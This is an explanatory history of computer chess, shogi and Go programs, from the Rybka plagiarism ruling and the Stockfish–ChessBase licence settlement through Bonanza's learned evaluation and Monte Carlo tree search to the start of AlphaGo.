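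Riis had a better case about which versions of Rybka the evidence covered. The copied Crafty code is the hardest evidence to explain away, but it came from a version of Rybka older than the first public release. The panel concentrated on Rybka 1.0 beta and examined nothing later than version 2.3.2a, while the annulled titles ran to 2010. The fourteen programmers had asked the ICGA to treat later versions as derivatives until proven otherwise. Kaufman had retuned the evaluation function by 2008, and it is unclear how much of Fruit was still in it.

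Some of the investigators also had a stake in the outcome. Hyatt, whose Crafty was one of the two programs in question, sat on the panel's three-person secretariat. So did Harvey Williamson of the HIARCS team, which inherited the 2008 title. Van den Herik, Levy and colleagues answered that a sports authority would not ignore a report of doping because it came from a rival, and that Levy had invited Rajlich six times to defend himself. Schröder, who had signed the complaint, asked to leave the panel and later encouraged Riis to write his articles.

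Rajlich and a fellow programmer, Chris Whittington, took the matter to the ethics commission of FIDE, the World Chess Federation. They received its ruling in 2015. Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015) reports that the commission held that the life ban lacked "a clear statutory basis" and that Rajlich had not been given sufficient procedural guarantees. The commission gave the ICGA a warning and invited it to change its statutes.

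Both sides claimed support from this ruling. In the forum thread *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, Hyatt maintained that the ICGA's only fault was not listing its penalties in advance. In FIDE's own summary, reproduced in Chess for All Ages' *Ethics in Chess Politics* (2015), the ICGA was "found guilty and sanctioned with a warning". But the commission found no evidence that the ICGA's executive had been biased, according to extracts posted in the same thread, and it left the interpretation of Rule 2 to the ICGA. The finding against Rybka therefore stood, and the commission faulted only the life ban.

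By 2013 the ICGA had rewritten Rule 2. The new version let entrants use other people's code if they had a legal right to it and named its source. It also required entrants to keep their own source code for a year after the tournament.

### Stockfish and its closed rivals

Romstad published Glaurung under the GPL, so anyone could build on it without disassembling anything or asking permission. In 2008 Marco Costalba built Stockfish from it, and Romstad and Joona Kiiski developed the new program with him, unpaid. They often simplified the program as they improved it. In version 2.1, they removed about 1,500 more lines than they added.

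Being open source did not put Stockfish in the lead right away. The developer of a closed engine could read the code of Fruit, Ippolit and Stockfish and add his own improvements, while the open projects could learn from his engine only by watching it play or reverse-engineering it. Houdini, a closed engine, benefited from this and dominated the Thoresen Chess Engines Competition (TCEC), an online event some regarded as the real world championship, until mid-2013.

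Komodo, by Kaufman and Don Dailey, was also closed-source. Its first commercial version, in 2011, was at least as strong as Rybka. It beat Stockfish in the TCEC final at the end of 2013, lost to it the following May and won again that December by 33½–30½. It won seven games in that last match, lost four and drew 53, which is too few decisive games to show which engine was better. Komodo cost $59.96, while Stockfish was free and about as strong.

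Rajlich thought that the top engines always improved together because ideas moved easily between them. He credited the progress of 2005 to Fruit, that of the next five years to Rybka and the latest gains to Houdini. Rybka and Houdini were closed-source, so secrecy slowed the spread of ideas but didn't stop it. However, source code shows which numbers an author chose, not how he arrived at them. A programmer who copied Rybka 3 got the results of Kaufman's tuning, but to improve on them he still had to run his own test games. Stockfish 3 introduced Fishtest in 2013, which made it possible to run such games on a large scale.

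Meanwhile, the ICGA title no longer went to the strongest engine. Stockfish's developers chose not to enter, and Komodo was still champion in 2022, according to *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*.

### The lawsuit against ChessBase

The GPL is meant to stop people from taking open code and giving nothing back, but it works only if somebody enforces it. In 2021 the German company ChessBase was selling Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6, two engines derived from Stockfish. The GPL allows people to sell modified programs, but Stockfish's developers complained in *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* that customers had received neither the licence nor the source code, and that few of them knew they had paid for a modified version of Stockfish.

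Lichess' *Settlement Reached in Stockfish v ChessBase* notes that ChessBase had claimed for years that Houdini was an original creation. Fat Fritz 2 had ChessBase's own neural network, but the Stockfish team and the developers of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) said that the rest was Stockfish with minimal changes.

Four months of negotiation led ChessBase to recall the Fat Fritz 2 DVD and stop selling Houdini 6, but the parties could not agree on the remaining issues. The developers then terminated ChessBase's licence, which would bar it from distributing Stockfish in any form. According to the developers, ChessBase kept distributing it, so Romstad and another developer, Stéphane Nicolet, sued in Munich. *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim* reports that at a hearing in July 2022 the judge confirmed that the developers could terminate the licence and asked the parties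 to try to settle.

Stockfish's developers and ChessBase settled in November 2022. ChessBase admitted that it had not complied with the GPL and agreed not to distribute Stockfish code until 7 November 2023, when the developers would restore its licence. It also agreed to appoint a compliance officer, credit Stockfish in its products and release any neural networks it made for Stockfish under the GPL or a compatible licence. The non-profit Software Freedom Conservancy would check ChessBase's future source releases, according to the organisation's *Stockfish* (2022).

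The Stockfish team asked for no damages, and ChessTech's *Chessbase won't have Stockfish for a year* (2022) reports that each side paid its own legal costs. Because the parties settled, the court never ruled on whether ChessBase had broken the licence.

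## How did shogi programs learn to judge positions?

Shogi programmers could borrow most of their search methods from chess, but they found it harder to write an evaluation function. Because captured pieces return to play, a material lead matters less than in chess, especially near the end of a game, and programmers cannot build endgame tables. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, concluded that a shogi program depends more on its evaluation function than a chess program does. Until the mid-2000s, programmers set nearly all the values in these functions by hand.

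### A chemist's program

Kunihito Hoki, who had a doctorate in chemistry from Tohoku University (Chessprogramming wiki, *Kunihito Hoki*), started his shogi program, Bonanza, in 2004 and worked on it in his free time. By 2006 he was a postdoctoral researcher in a chemistry group at the University of Toronto. He knew little about shogi. *The 16th CSA World Computer Shogi Championships* (Grimbergen, 2006) reports that he relied on publications about computer chess and discovered the literature on computer shogi only after he had written his program.

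Hoki built Bonanza like a chess engine, with bitboards and a search that considered every legal move. Reijer Grimbergen, a university researcher who wrote the rival program Spear, later read the code and found that both programs generally followed Crafty. In the notes to a later version, *Bonanza Feliz 0.0*, Hoki (2010) also credited Fruit with a way of deciding which late moves to search less deeply. Open chess code therefore shaped Bonanza's search. Hoki's main contribution was the program's evaluation function.

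Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2006 on its first entry, scoring six points out of seven in the final. It ran on a two-processor laptop and searched about 800,000 positions a second, compared with about 500,000 for Gekisashi, the defending champion.

Bonanza was also lucky. Gekisashi missed a forced checkmate against it that the commercial version of Gekisashi found instantly. YSS, another former champion, beat Bonanza but then dropped points to weaker opponents. After the tournament, Bonanza lost an exhibition game to a top amateur. Seven games were too few to show that Bonanza was the strongest program, but its rivals soon had better reasons to take Hoki's method seriously.

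### Learning from professional games

Hoki's method adjusts the weights in the evaluation function, the numbers that set how much each feature of a position is worth, until the program chooses the moves that professionals played. Chess researchers had been trying this since the 1980s. The builders of Deep Thought improved it by comparing the positions at the end of searched lines instead of those immediately after each move. In 2001 Gerald Tesauro of IBM used a smooth curve to measure how far a program's choices differed from the experts', but he adjusted fewer than 200 weights, while Hoki found a way to adjust millions.

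The procedure repeats three steps:

1. For every position in a collection of professional games, the program tries each legal move, follows it with a short search of captures, and records the final position of the best line.
2. It scores those final positions and compares the score of the professional's move with the score of every other move.
3. It raises or lowers each weight by one unit, whichever brings the program closer to the professionals' choices overall.

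Searching takes most of the time, so the program repeats steps 2 and 3 thirty-two times before it searches again. It eventually has to search again because new weights can change which line is best.

Hoki and Kaneko define the disagreement that the program tries to reduce as

*J* = Σₚ Σₘ *T*(*s*(played) − *s*(*m*)), where *T*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(*ax*))

Here *p* runs over the positions and *m* over the legal moves that the professional did not play. The score *s* is from the point of view of the player making the move. *T* is close to 0 when the professional's move scores far above the alternative and close to 1 when it scores far below, so the total roughly counts the moves that the program wrongly prefers. Hoki and Kaneko set *a* to 0.0273 so that a difference of 100 points, a little less than a pawn, has a large effect.

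Suppose a professional defended the king when the only alternative was to win a pawn. The program's search scores the defensive move at 120 and the pawn capture at 170:

- The difference is −50, and *T* = 1/(1 + e^(−1.365)) = 0.80.
- The program raises the weights of features found only after the defensive move, such as a gold general beside the king, and lowers those found only after the capture. Features found in both positions cancel out.
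- After many rounds the defensive move scores 160 and the capture 130. The difference is now +30, and *T* falls to 0.31.

In practice every weight affects many positions, so the program changes it in the direction that helps most in total. The curve gives close decisions the most influence. Raising a difference from −50 to 0 cuts *T* by 0.30, but raising it from −300 to −250 cuts *T* by less than 0.001, so a single baffling professional move cannot distort the weights much.

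The formula needs two additions to work on a large scale. Doubling all the weights would leave the program's choice of moves unchanged, so Hoki and Kaneko fix the total value of the 13 piece types at 6,500. They also add a small penalty for every positional weight that is not zero. Without this penalty, the program agreed increasingly often with the games it had trained on but less often with other games. The penalty left 96.3 percent of the weights at zero.

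The full evaluation function has about 46.7 million weights. Nearly all of them score a combination of a king's square and the type, owner and location of two other pieces. No programmer could set so many by hand. But at most 2,800 features are present in any one position, and the program can update the sum of their weights after each move.

Hoki and Kaneko trained this function on about 47,500 games, which contained 368 million pairs of a professional's move and an alternative. Two hundred rounds of training took about a week on one workstation. The program then chose the professional's move 37 percent of the time in games it had not trained on. In matches at equal search depth, it won about 80 percent of games against a version without the weights for a king and two other pieces.

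Those matches were between two versions of the same program, which tends to exaggerate progress. A better test was against GPS Shogi, a University of Tokyo program that had reached the championship final with a mostly hand-tuned evaluation function. Each side searched 400,000 positions per move. A smaller version of Hoki's function, which scored only a king and one other piece at a time, won 59.4 percent of its games. Tesauro's method, starting from the same weights, never won more than 19.5 percent.

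The quality of the training games also mattered. When Hoki and Kaneko trained the function on amateurs' online games, it won only 33 to 43 percent of its games against the version trained mainly on professional games. Games by stronger amateurs generally gave better results. Japanese professionals had left decades of published games to learn from. Hoki and Kaneko also added about 39,000 learned weights to the chess program Crafty, but it improved only modestly.

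### Learning the method from papers and from code

Hoki first described his method in Japanese in 2006. Hoki and Kaneko counted how many of the top five programs at each championship used it or something influenced by it. They found one in 2006, Bonanza itself, two in each of the next two years, and all five in 2009.

Hoki released the source code early that year. The shogi blogger takodori reports in *Source file of the engine of Bonanza became downloadable* that it appeared in the Computer Shogi Association's online library on 27 January. Anyone could change and share the code, but commercial use required permission.

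Grimbergen writes in *The 19th CSA World Computer Shogi Championships* (2009) that he had read Hoki's papers but still could not program the method. Once he had the released code, he got the learning part working in less than two weeks, working a couple of hours in the evenings.

This is one programmer's experience. Grimbergen had an advantage because Spear and Bonanza were built alike, and he had little time to work from the papers because he was about to start a new job. Other programmers had managed without the code. Grimbergen wrote that everybody except him seemed to know how to implement the method, and that many entrants in 2009 took pride in not reading Hoki's code. So publishing the code cannot explain why all five leading programs used the method that year, though it did help Grimbergen, for whom the papers had not been enough.

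But working code was not enough to make Spear strong. Grimbergen had designed his own evaluation features, but even after long training they missed important aspects of shogi. A version of Spear with Bonanza's features beat all the other versions, so he entered the tournament with a slightly retuned version of those features. Afterward he tried the newer weights that Hoki had released two days before the tournament began, and Spear gained more than 100 Elo points. The teams behind Gekisashi and YSS had also tried the learning method and failed to improve their programs.

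Hoki also benefited from publishing. By April 2010, readers had reported four bugs, and another programmer had shown him how to detect forced checkmates more efficiently.

The new program Monju made the fullest use of his code in 2009. It ran six copies of Bonanza, added small random changes to each copy's evaluation function, and played the move that most of them chose. In tests it won about 58 percent of its games against the original, a lead of about 56 Elo points. It required three eight-processor machines. Monju came third in the championship, two places above Bonanza, although Bonanza won their game in the final.

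GPS Shogi was the champion that year. Its team had used a handcrafted evaluation function until 2008, then switched to a variant of Hoki's method, and the program improved dramatically. The team published its own code and created floodgate, a server on which shogi programs play each other. One member, Tomoyuki Kaneko, became Hoki's co-author.

### The library rule

Championship entrants could reuse Hoki's code because the rules had changed four years before he published it. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (Takizawa, 2020) explains that programs had to be original in the part that chooses moves, but that from 2005 entrants could build some of that part from code registered in an official library. The Computer Shogi Association wanted to make it easier for newcomers to enter, to let the field build on earlier work, and to give people who had improved only one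 part of a program a chance to show it. Chess programmers had no such library, and the ICGA spent 2011 deciding whether Rybka contained undeclared code.

The association also limited how many programs using the same library could advance. In 2011 no more than two could pass the first preliminary stage, and only one could pass the second. The number of programs using the Bonanza library rose from five in 2011 to ten in 2015, when they made up about a quarter of the field.

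The rule had little visible effect on the number of entrants at first. Between 37 and 43 entered each year from 2005 to 2015, fewer than the 55 in 2001, before the rule existed. The number then rose to between 50 and 56 in most years from 2016 to 2022. The quality of new entrants is better evidence of the rule's effect. Before Bonanza won in 2006, observers had thought it impossible for a newcomer to win, but newcomers won again in 2018 and 2019. In 2024 a 16-year-old's program finished fourth.

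Programs became more alike, however. According to *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2019)* (Takizawa, 2019), every finalist in 2019 used YaneuraOu, a library by Motohiro Isozaki, whose own program won. The runner-up combined nine libraries. The organisers gave awards to the five best programs that used no libraries, none of which had reached the final.

Takizawa, who has written many papers on the championship's history, accepts that the rule took away the pleasure of making everything by hand, but has no doubt that it quickly raised the standard of play. From 2020 the association also let entrants use anyone's program with the author's explicit or tacit permission, and other people's training code and training data without asking. Entrants still had to make a clear technical contribution of their own.

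### Matches against professionals

In March 2007 Bonanza lost to Akira Watanabe, who held one of the main professional titles. Official matches then stopped for several years. The Japan Shogi Association did not let professionals play computers in public without a certain amount of sponsorship, and takodori says that nobody offered to pay.

The next match, in January 2012, was between Bonkras, the 2011 champion and a descendant of Bonanza, and Kunio Yonenaga, a former top player and the association's president. Yonenaga had a computer with Bonkras installed to practise on. Bonkras was somebody else's program, but it had inherited a weakness from Hoki's Bonanza, and Hoki told Yonenaga that related programs behaved strangely if he moved his king on his first turn. Yonenaga followed the advice and seemed to be containing the program for a while, but Bonkras won.

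Takizawa lists 20 major games between programs and professionals from 2012 to 2017. The programs won 14, lost five and drew one. Three of the five losses came in 2015, so the programs' advantage did not grow steadily.

Issei Yamamoto's Ponanza won all seven of its games on the list. In 2009 it had finished only 13th of 24 in the first preliminary stage of the computer championship. Yamamoto used a variant of Hoki's learning method, and in 2015 Ponanza won all seven games in the championship final. In April and May 2017 it won both its games against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, the oldest in professional shogi. Between those two games its successor, Ponanza Chainer, lost the computer championship to the program elmo, so the best shogi program was by then probably further ahead of the Meijin than the match showed.

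### From university teams to Heroz

The champions from 2005 to 2024 came from different kinds of producer:

| Year | Champion | Developed by |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, 2008, 2010 | Gekisashi | University of Tokyo group |
| 2006 | Bonanza | Hoki, as a hobbyist |
| 2007 | YSS | individual developer |
| 2009, 2012 | GPS Shogi | University of Tokyo team |
| 2011 | Bonkras | individual developer, using Bonanza |
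| 2013 | Bonanza | Hoki, now a university researcher |
| 2014 | Apery | individual developer |
| 2015, 2016 | Ponanza | Issei Yamamoto |
| 2017, 2021 | elmo | individual developer |
| 2018 | Hefeweizen | small independent team |
| 2019 | YaneuraOu | Motohiro Isozaki |
| 2020 (online event) | Suisho | individual developer |
| 2022, 2023 | dlshogi with Heroz | company-backed team |
| 2024 | Hey, you wanna be a CSA member? | independent entrants |

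University of Tokyo groups won 10 of the 15 championships from 1998 to 2012, four of them with an earlier program called IS Shogi. After 2013 individuals and small teams took over, building on published libraries. Most of these later champions used much more than Hoki's method, and the 2024 winner used an NNUE network.

The program dlshogi instead used a large neural network and the kind of tree search that DeepMind had used in Go. It finished 17th in the second preliminary stage of the 2019 championship, then won the title in 2022 and 2023. Takizawa's *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)* records that in 2024 it beat the eventual champion and finished level on points, but lost the title on a tiebreak.

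The association does not limit hardware, which favours entrants with money, but the biggest machine does not always win. In 2019 YaneuraOu won on a 52-core computer, ahead of rivals with 240 and 249 cores.

In May 2026, Hisui won from a field of 55 as a first-time entrant. Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second-move shogi players* (2026) identifies its developer as Yuhei Omori, an AI engineer at Heroz. Hisui finished level with Ryfamate and won on a tiebreak. The side moving first scored 83.9 percent in the final (23½ points from 28 games). Each finalist played seven games, so half of them moved first four times and the other half three times, a difference large enough to decide such a close contest.

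Heroz's dlshogi came third, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *HEROZ Shogi AI 'Hyocho' Wins 36th World Computer Shogi Championship* (2026), which misnames Hisui in its title. The article presents Hisui's win and dlshogi's third place as evidence of Heroz's technical ability. The company produced the 2026 champion if Omori wrote Hisui as part of his job, but if he wrote it in his own time, a hobbyist did, as in 2006.

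## Who made search work in Go?

Shogi programmers kept the alpha-beta search they had borrowed from chess and used machine learning to improve its evaluation function. Go programmers spent decades looking for an evaluation function good enough to make alpha-beta useful, and eventually gave up on both.

Go's size makes it hard to search. After one move by each side, chess can reach 400 positions and Go about 130,000, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives the number of moves available in a typical Go position as about 200, more than five times as many as in chess. Searching four plies ahead without pruning therefore requires examining 1.6 billion positions, roughly a thousand times as many as in chess.

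But programs were also weak on the small 9×9 board, so board size alone does not explain their weakness. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), pointed out that 9×9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, yet chess methods had not produced a program that could beat experienced players. A chess engine can play out the captures and then count material, but most Go positions remain unsettled even when there is nothing to capture, so the search has no good place to stop.

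Programmers instead built programs that typically had several thousand hand-made patterns, special searches for captures and for whether a group of stones could survive, and a narrow, shallow search of the whole board, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013). Progress was slow. The winner of the yearly Ing Cup for programs played strong young humans, and the program was given extra stones on the board before the game to make up for being weaker. Mark Boon's Goliath won with 17 extra stones in 1991, and Chen Zhixing's HandTalk won with 11 in 1997. Players normally use at most nine, and no program had won with nine when the cup ended in 2000.

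### A physicist's random games

A finished game of Go is much easier to score than an unfinished one. Bernd Brügmann, of the Max Planck Institute of Physics in Munich, built a program that used this fact. In *Monte Carlo Go* (1993), he proposed playing random moves to the end of the game, counting the points, repeating this hundreds of times and choosing the move with the best average. Physicists call this kind of sampling a Monte Carlo method. Bruce Abramson had already suggested in 1990 that random play could evaluate positions in games without chance.

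Brügmann's program, Gobble, gave each move the average result of all the random games in which the player had made that move, whether early or late. Both sides then tried their moves in order of these averages, with random swaps that became rarer as the sampling went on. He took this scheme from simulated annealing, a technique modelled on the slow cooling of metals.

Apart from the rules, the only Go knowledge in Gobble was a restriction against filling in the last spaces that kept its own groups alive. Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and each rank is worth one extra stone. Brügmann estimated Gobble at about 25 kyu on the 9×9 board, while a person who has played a few games is typically 30 to 35 kyu.

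The main obstacle was computing power, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. If results vary by about 100 points, it takes about 10,000 games to find a move's value to within one point. Brügmann developed Gobble on a PC with a 286 processor, which took about a minute to play several hundred games. He suggested adding patterns to the random games and running them on parallel computers, and later programs did both.

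Bruegmann held a research post, but he worked on Go as a hobby. In a directory of Go programmers, he listed his interests as quantum gravity and "a few computer go experiments on the side". His program, Gobble, was much weaker than the hand-built programs of its time, and Coulom writes in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that nobody took it seriously.

Bruno Bouzy, Tristan Cazenave and Bernard Helmstetter, university researchers in Paris, took up the idea around 2000. Bouzy and Helmstetter replaced the annealing with plain random games, and saved time by dropping any move that looked statistically unlikely to be the best. Their work soon reached the University of Alberta, where Enzenberger (2004) presented it to the Go seminar in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*. The university later produced a leading Go program.

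Bouzy also combined random games with his older program, Indigo, which used Go knowledge to choose the moves worth sampling. He built a search tree one level at a time and kept only the best-looking moves at each level. This method could permanently discard a good move whose strength only became clear deeper in the tree.

### Crazy Stone and the UCT rule

Rémi Coulom, a computer scientist in Lille, thanked Bouzy and Guillaume Chaslot for introducing him to Monte Carlo Go. His program, Crazy Stone, sampled each move in proportion to its estimated chance of being better than the current favourite. That chance could become small but never zero, so the program never discarded a move completely. Each random game added to a single tree in memory, so the program could stop at any moment and use the results of every game played so far.

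Coulom still had to decide how to score a position from the results of its moves. Using the best move's average result overrated positions by a mean of 37 points after 128 random games, because the top move was usually just the luckiest. Averaging over all the games underrated them by about three points. After 262,144 games, both methods were off by less than a point. Crazy Stone used a mixture that moved from the overall average towards the best move as the number of games grew.

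Crazy Stone won 61 of 100 games against Indigo on the 9×9 board. Against GNU Go, a free program built on hand-written knowledge, it won 25 percent of games with four minutes per game and 36 percent with sixteen. GNU Go used about 22 seconds per game. Later in 2006, Crazy Stone won the 9×9 event at the Computer Olympiad, which GNU Go also entered. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board would be reasonable on the full 19×19 board.

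The same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in Budapest gave the method a simple rule with a mathematical guarantee. They drew on the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide his plays between the one that has paid best and those he has hardly tried. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, they treated every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem and called the result UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees.

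Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program moves down the stored tree, choosing the move with the highest score each time, until it reaches a position that it has not yet stored.
2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays random or nearly random moves from there to the end of the game and counts who won.
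4. **Backpropagation.** It updates the number of games and wins for every stored position on the path.

The program then usually plays the move it has tried most often. During selection, UCT gives move *j* the score

*w*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ + *C* · √(ln *n* / *n*ⱼ)

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of times the program has tried the move, *w*ⱼ is the number of those games won by the player making the move, and *n* is the total number of tries for all moves in the position. The first term is the move's average result. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves the program has tried less, and the constant *C* scales it.

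Suppose a position has two moves, A with 60 wins in 100 tries and B with 12 wins in 25, and *C* is 1. Then *n* is 125, and ln 125 is 4.83:

- A scores 0.60 + √(4.83/100) = 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82.
- B scores 0.48 + √(4.83/25) = 0.48 + 0.44 = 0.92.

The program tries B, although A has the better record, because 25 games are too few to judge B reliably. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so if B keeps winning 48 percent of the time, the program returns to A after 18 more tries. With *C* at 0.5, it would have chosen A immediately, with a score of 0.71 to B's 0.70.

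The tree therefore grows deepest along the strongest lines. As the program spends more of its simulations on each side's best moves, the averages approach the minimax values. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing a wrong move falls towards zero as the number of simulations grows, though this can take a very long time. They tested UCT on artificial game trees and a sailing problem, not on Go. On the game trees, it had to examine about as many positions as alpha-beta search to find the right move reliably.

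According to *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), UCT played chess poorly compared with a shallow minimax search, even when given a good evaluation function. So the lack of an evaluation function, which had made alpha-beta search fail in Go, was not the only reason UCT did better there.

### MoGo's better random games

MoGo was the first Go program to use UCT. According to computer-go.info, it began during Yizao Wang's internship at INRIA, the French national computer science institute, and the École Polytechnique, where he worked with Sylvain Gelly, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly say they took the tree structure from Crazy Stone and based their patterns on Indigo's. They thanked Coulom for sharing his experience.

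Their main improvement was to the simulations. Purely random moves land all over the board and make little sense as a game. If the last move threatened to capture stones, MoGo tried to save them. Otherwise it looked at the eight points around the last move for moves that fit small patterns and were often good replies, such as cutting two groups apart. If it found none, it looked for captures, and it played at random only if there were none of those either.

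Adding patterns raised MoGo's score against GNU Go from 41 to 80 percent with 70,000 simulations per move on the 9×9 board, a gain of about 300 Elo points against that one opponent. Tripling the thinking time from 20 to 60 seconds a move in the version without patterns gained only about 70 points. On CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other, the first version was rated 1647 and the improved one almost 2200.

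The patterns helped because they produced sensible local exchanges, not because they found stronger moves in general. When MoGo applied them across the whole board, its simulations became less accurate. Later research found that a stronger simulation player does not always make a stronger program, and that it matters more that the two sides' mistakes in the simulations balance out.

Gelly and Silver, in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007), then brought back Brügmann's way of averaging. Gelly was in Paris and David Silver at the University of Alberta. UCT learns about a move only when the program plays it immediately, so it starts with very little information about each one. In Go, a good move is often still good ten moves later. Their method, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), also counts the simulations in which the player made the move later on:

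score = (1 − *β*) × average when played now + *β* × average when played now or later

The weight *β* starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as direct evidence builds up. In an example by Gelly and colleagues, the program lost the only game in which it played a certain move at once, but won seven of the nine in which it played that move at any time. RAVE gives bad estimates when a move is vital now and harmful later, as happens in close fighting, but it clearly improved most strong programs.

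When MoGo used RAVE, it played best with *C* set to zero, which removes the UCT bonus. Couëtoux and colleagues concluded that on large problems the bandit formula matters much less than the quality of the simulations and the Go knowledge that guides the tree. UCT gave programmers a simple method and a proof, but much of MoGo's strength came from its own patterns and from ideas that Brügmann, Bouzy and Coulom had developed earlier.

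### Games against professionals

In 2007 MoGo won the Computer Olympiad on the full board, though Coulom had doubted that such a search could do this. The best programs before MCTS had ranked about 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. Zen, which used MCTS, had reached 4 dan there by early 2011 and 6 dan by November 2013, eleven ranks above the old programs.

Programs also needed fewer extra stones over time to beat professionals, as these wins on the full board show. Professional dan ranks are a separate scale that runs from 1 to 9.

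| Date | Program | Professional | Extra stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | 7 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 |

Couëtoux and colleagues, who compiled the results, listed only wins, even when the program lost other games in the same match. But their own estimate for 2013 also put the best programs about four stones behind the top professionals. On the 9×9 board, programs could win without extra stones. MoGo beat a professional in a fast game in 2007, and Fuego, Alberta's program, beat Chou in 2009. But Zen lost six straight 9×9 games to three professionals in November 2012.

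More computing power was bringing smaller gains. On the full board, MoGo with 2,000 simulations per move beat MoGo with 1,000 in 90.5 percent of games. With 512,000 simulations against 256,000, it won only 58.5 percent. Tests of a program against itself also tend to exaggerate gains.

Part of the problem was fights in which two groups race to capture each other. Many orders of moves lead to the same result, and the program spent time needlessly comparing them, while a human could count the moves left for each side. MCTS also judged slow, long-term plans badly, because their effects appeared only in the simulations, where play was careless. Plaat writes in *Learning to Play* (2020) that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years before 2016.

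### Who carried the method on

The method spread quickly once it won tournaments. Even GNU Go, the program that Crazy Stone and MoGo had used as a yardstick, gained a Monte Carlo mode. Its manual, published by the GNU project, explains that one set of patterns approximates MoGo's early ones, as its developers had described them in a research report, *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go*. The winners of the Computer Olympiad on the full board came from several kinds of producer:

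| Year | Winner | Developed by |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | MoGo | French university and INRIA researchers |
| 2008 | Many Faces of Go | David Fotland, as a commercial program |
| 2009, 2011, 2013 | Zen | Yoji Ojima, as a commercial program |
| 2010 | Erica | Aja Huang, a doctoral student in Taiwan |

Fotland was selling Many Faces of Go long before MCTS, and Brügmann had tested Gobble against a version of it. Fotland rebuilt Many Faces of Go around MCTS within about two years of Coulom's paper.

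Universities also produced open-source programs. Markus Enzenberger and Martin Müller worked on Fuego at Alberta, and in 2010 it won the UEC Cup, the largest tournament for full-board programs. Petr Baudiš started Pachi as a student in Prague. Other researchers could change one part of these programs and test the result without writing a Go program from scratch.

The strongest programs of the early 2010s belonged to individuals who kept their code private. Ojima developed Zen alone and sold it in Japan, and Coulom turned Crazy Stone into a commercial product. Both programs used published methods, so their advantage came from the details. Zen's simulations contained much more Go knowledge than MoGo's, and according to Couëtoux and colleagues, writing such knowledge into MCTS was still a black art, with little published about it. By 2013 they considered adding this knowledge the main obstacle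 to further progress.

### Networks that predict expert moves

In December 2014 two teams reported that neural networks could learn much of this knowledge from game records. Coulom and others had already used experts' games to estimate the value of small patterns, much as Kunihito Hoki had done for piece combinations in shogi. The new programs used deep convolutional networks, which had recently transformed image recognition. Each layer of such a network applies the same small pattern detectors at every point on the board, and later layers combine the results to detect larger shapes. The network outputs a probability for every legal move, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the move the expert played.

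In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh described a network that predicted experts' moves. They built the board's symmetries into the network so that it did not have to learn the same shape separately for every rotation and reflection. It predicted the expert's move in 41.1 percent of positions in one collection of games and 44.4 percent in another. Playing the move it rated most likely, without looking ahead, it consistently beat GNU Go and won some games against Fuego, using a fraction of Fuego's time.

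Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver trained a larger network, with 12 layers, and reported the results in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). The network predicted the expert's move in 55 percent of positions, about as often as a 6-dan human. Without search, it won 97 percent of its games against GNU Go and played about as well as a Monte Carlo tree search program that simulated a million positions per move.

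A network that guesses moves as well as a 6-dan player can still play worse than one, because a single bad mistake can lose a game in which most of the moves are right. But the network was good at picking out moves worth considering, and MCTS could check what happened after them.

Maddison's team had Google's resources, but two of its members had learned about Go programming at universities. Huang had written Erica as a student, with Coulom as one of his supervisors, and Silver had worked on RAVE with Gelly. Both were now at DeepMind, which later combined neural networks with tree search in AlphaGo.

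## What did DeepMind add, and how soon did others rebuild it?

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo by combining its 2014 move-predicting network with tree search. It also added a working evaluation function, which Go programmers had lacked for decades.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described a program with two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives every legal move a probability, as the 2014 network did. A value network estimates who will win from a position. DeepMind trained them in three stages:

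1. A policy network learned to predict human experts' moves from about 30 million positions.
2. That network played against earlier copies of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely.
3. A value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself.

During a game, the search concentrated on moves that the policy network rated highly. It scored each new position partly with the value network and partly by playing a fast simulated game to the end. The developers found that this mixture worked better than either method alone, and that the policy network from stage 2 beat the one from stage 1 but guided the search less well, perhaps because it considered too few moves. AlphaGo therefore searched with the stage 1 network, which had learned from humans, and self-play helped mainly by training the value network.

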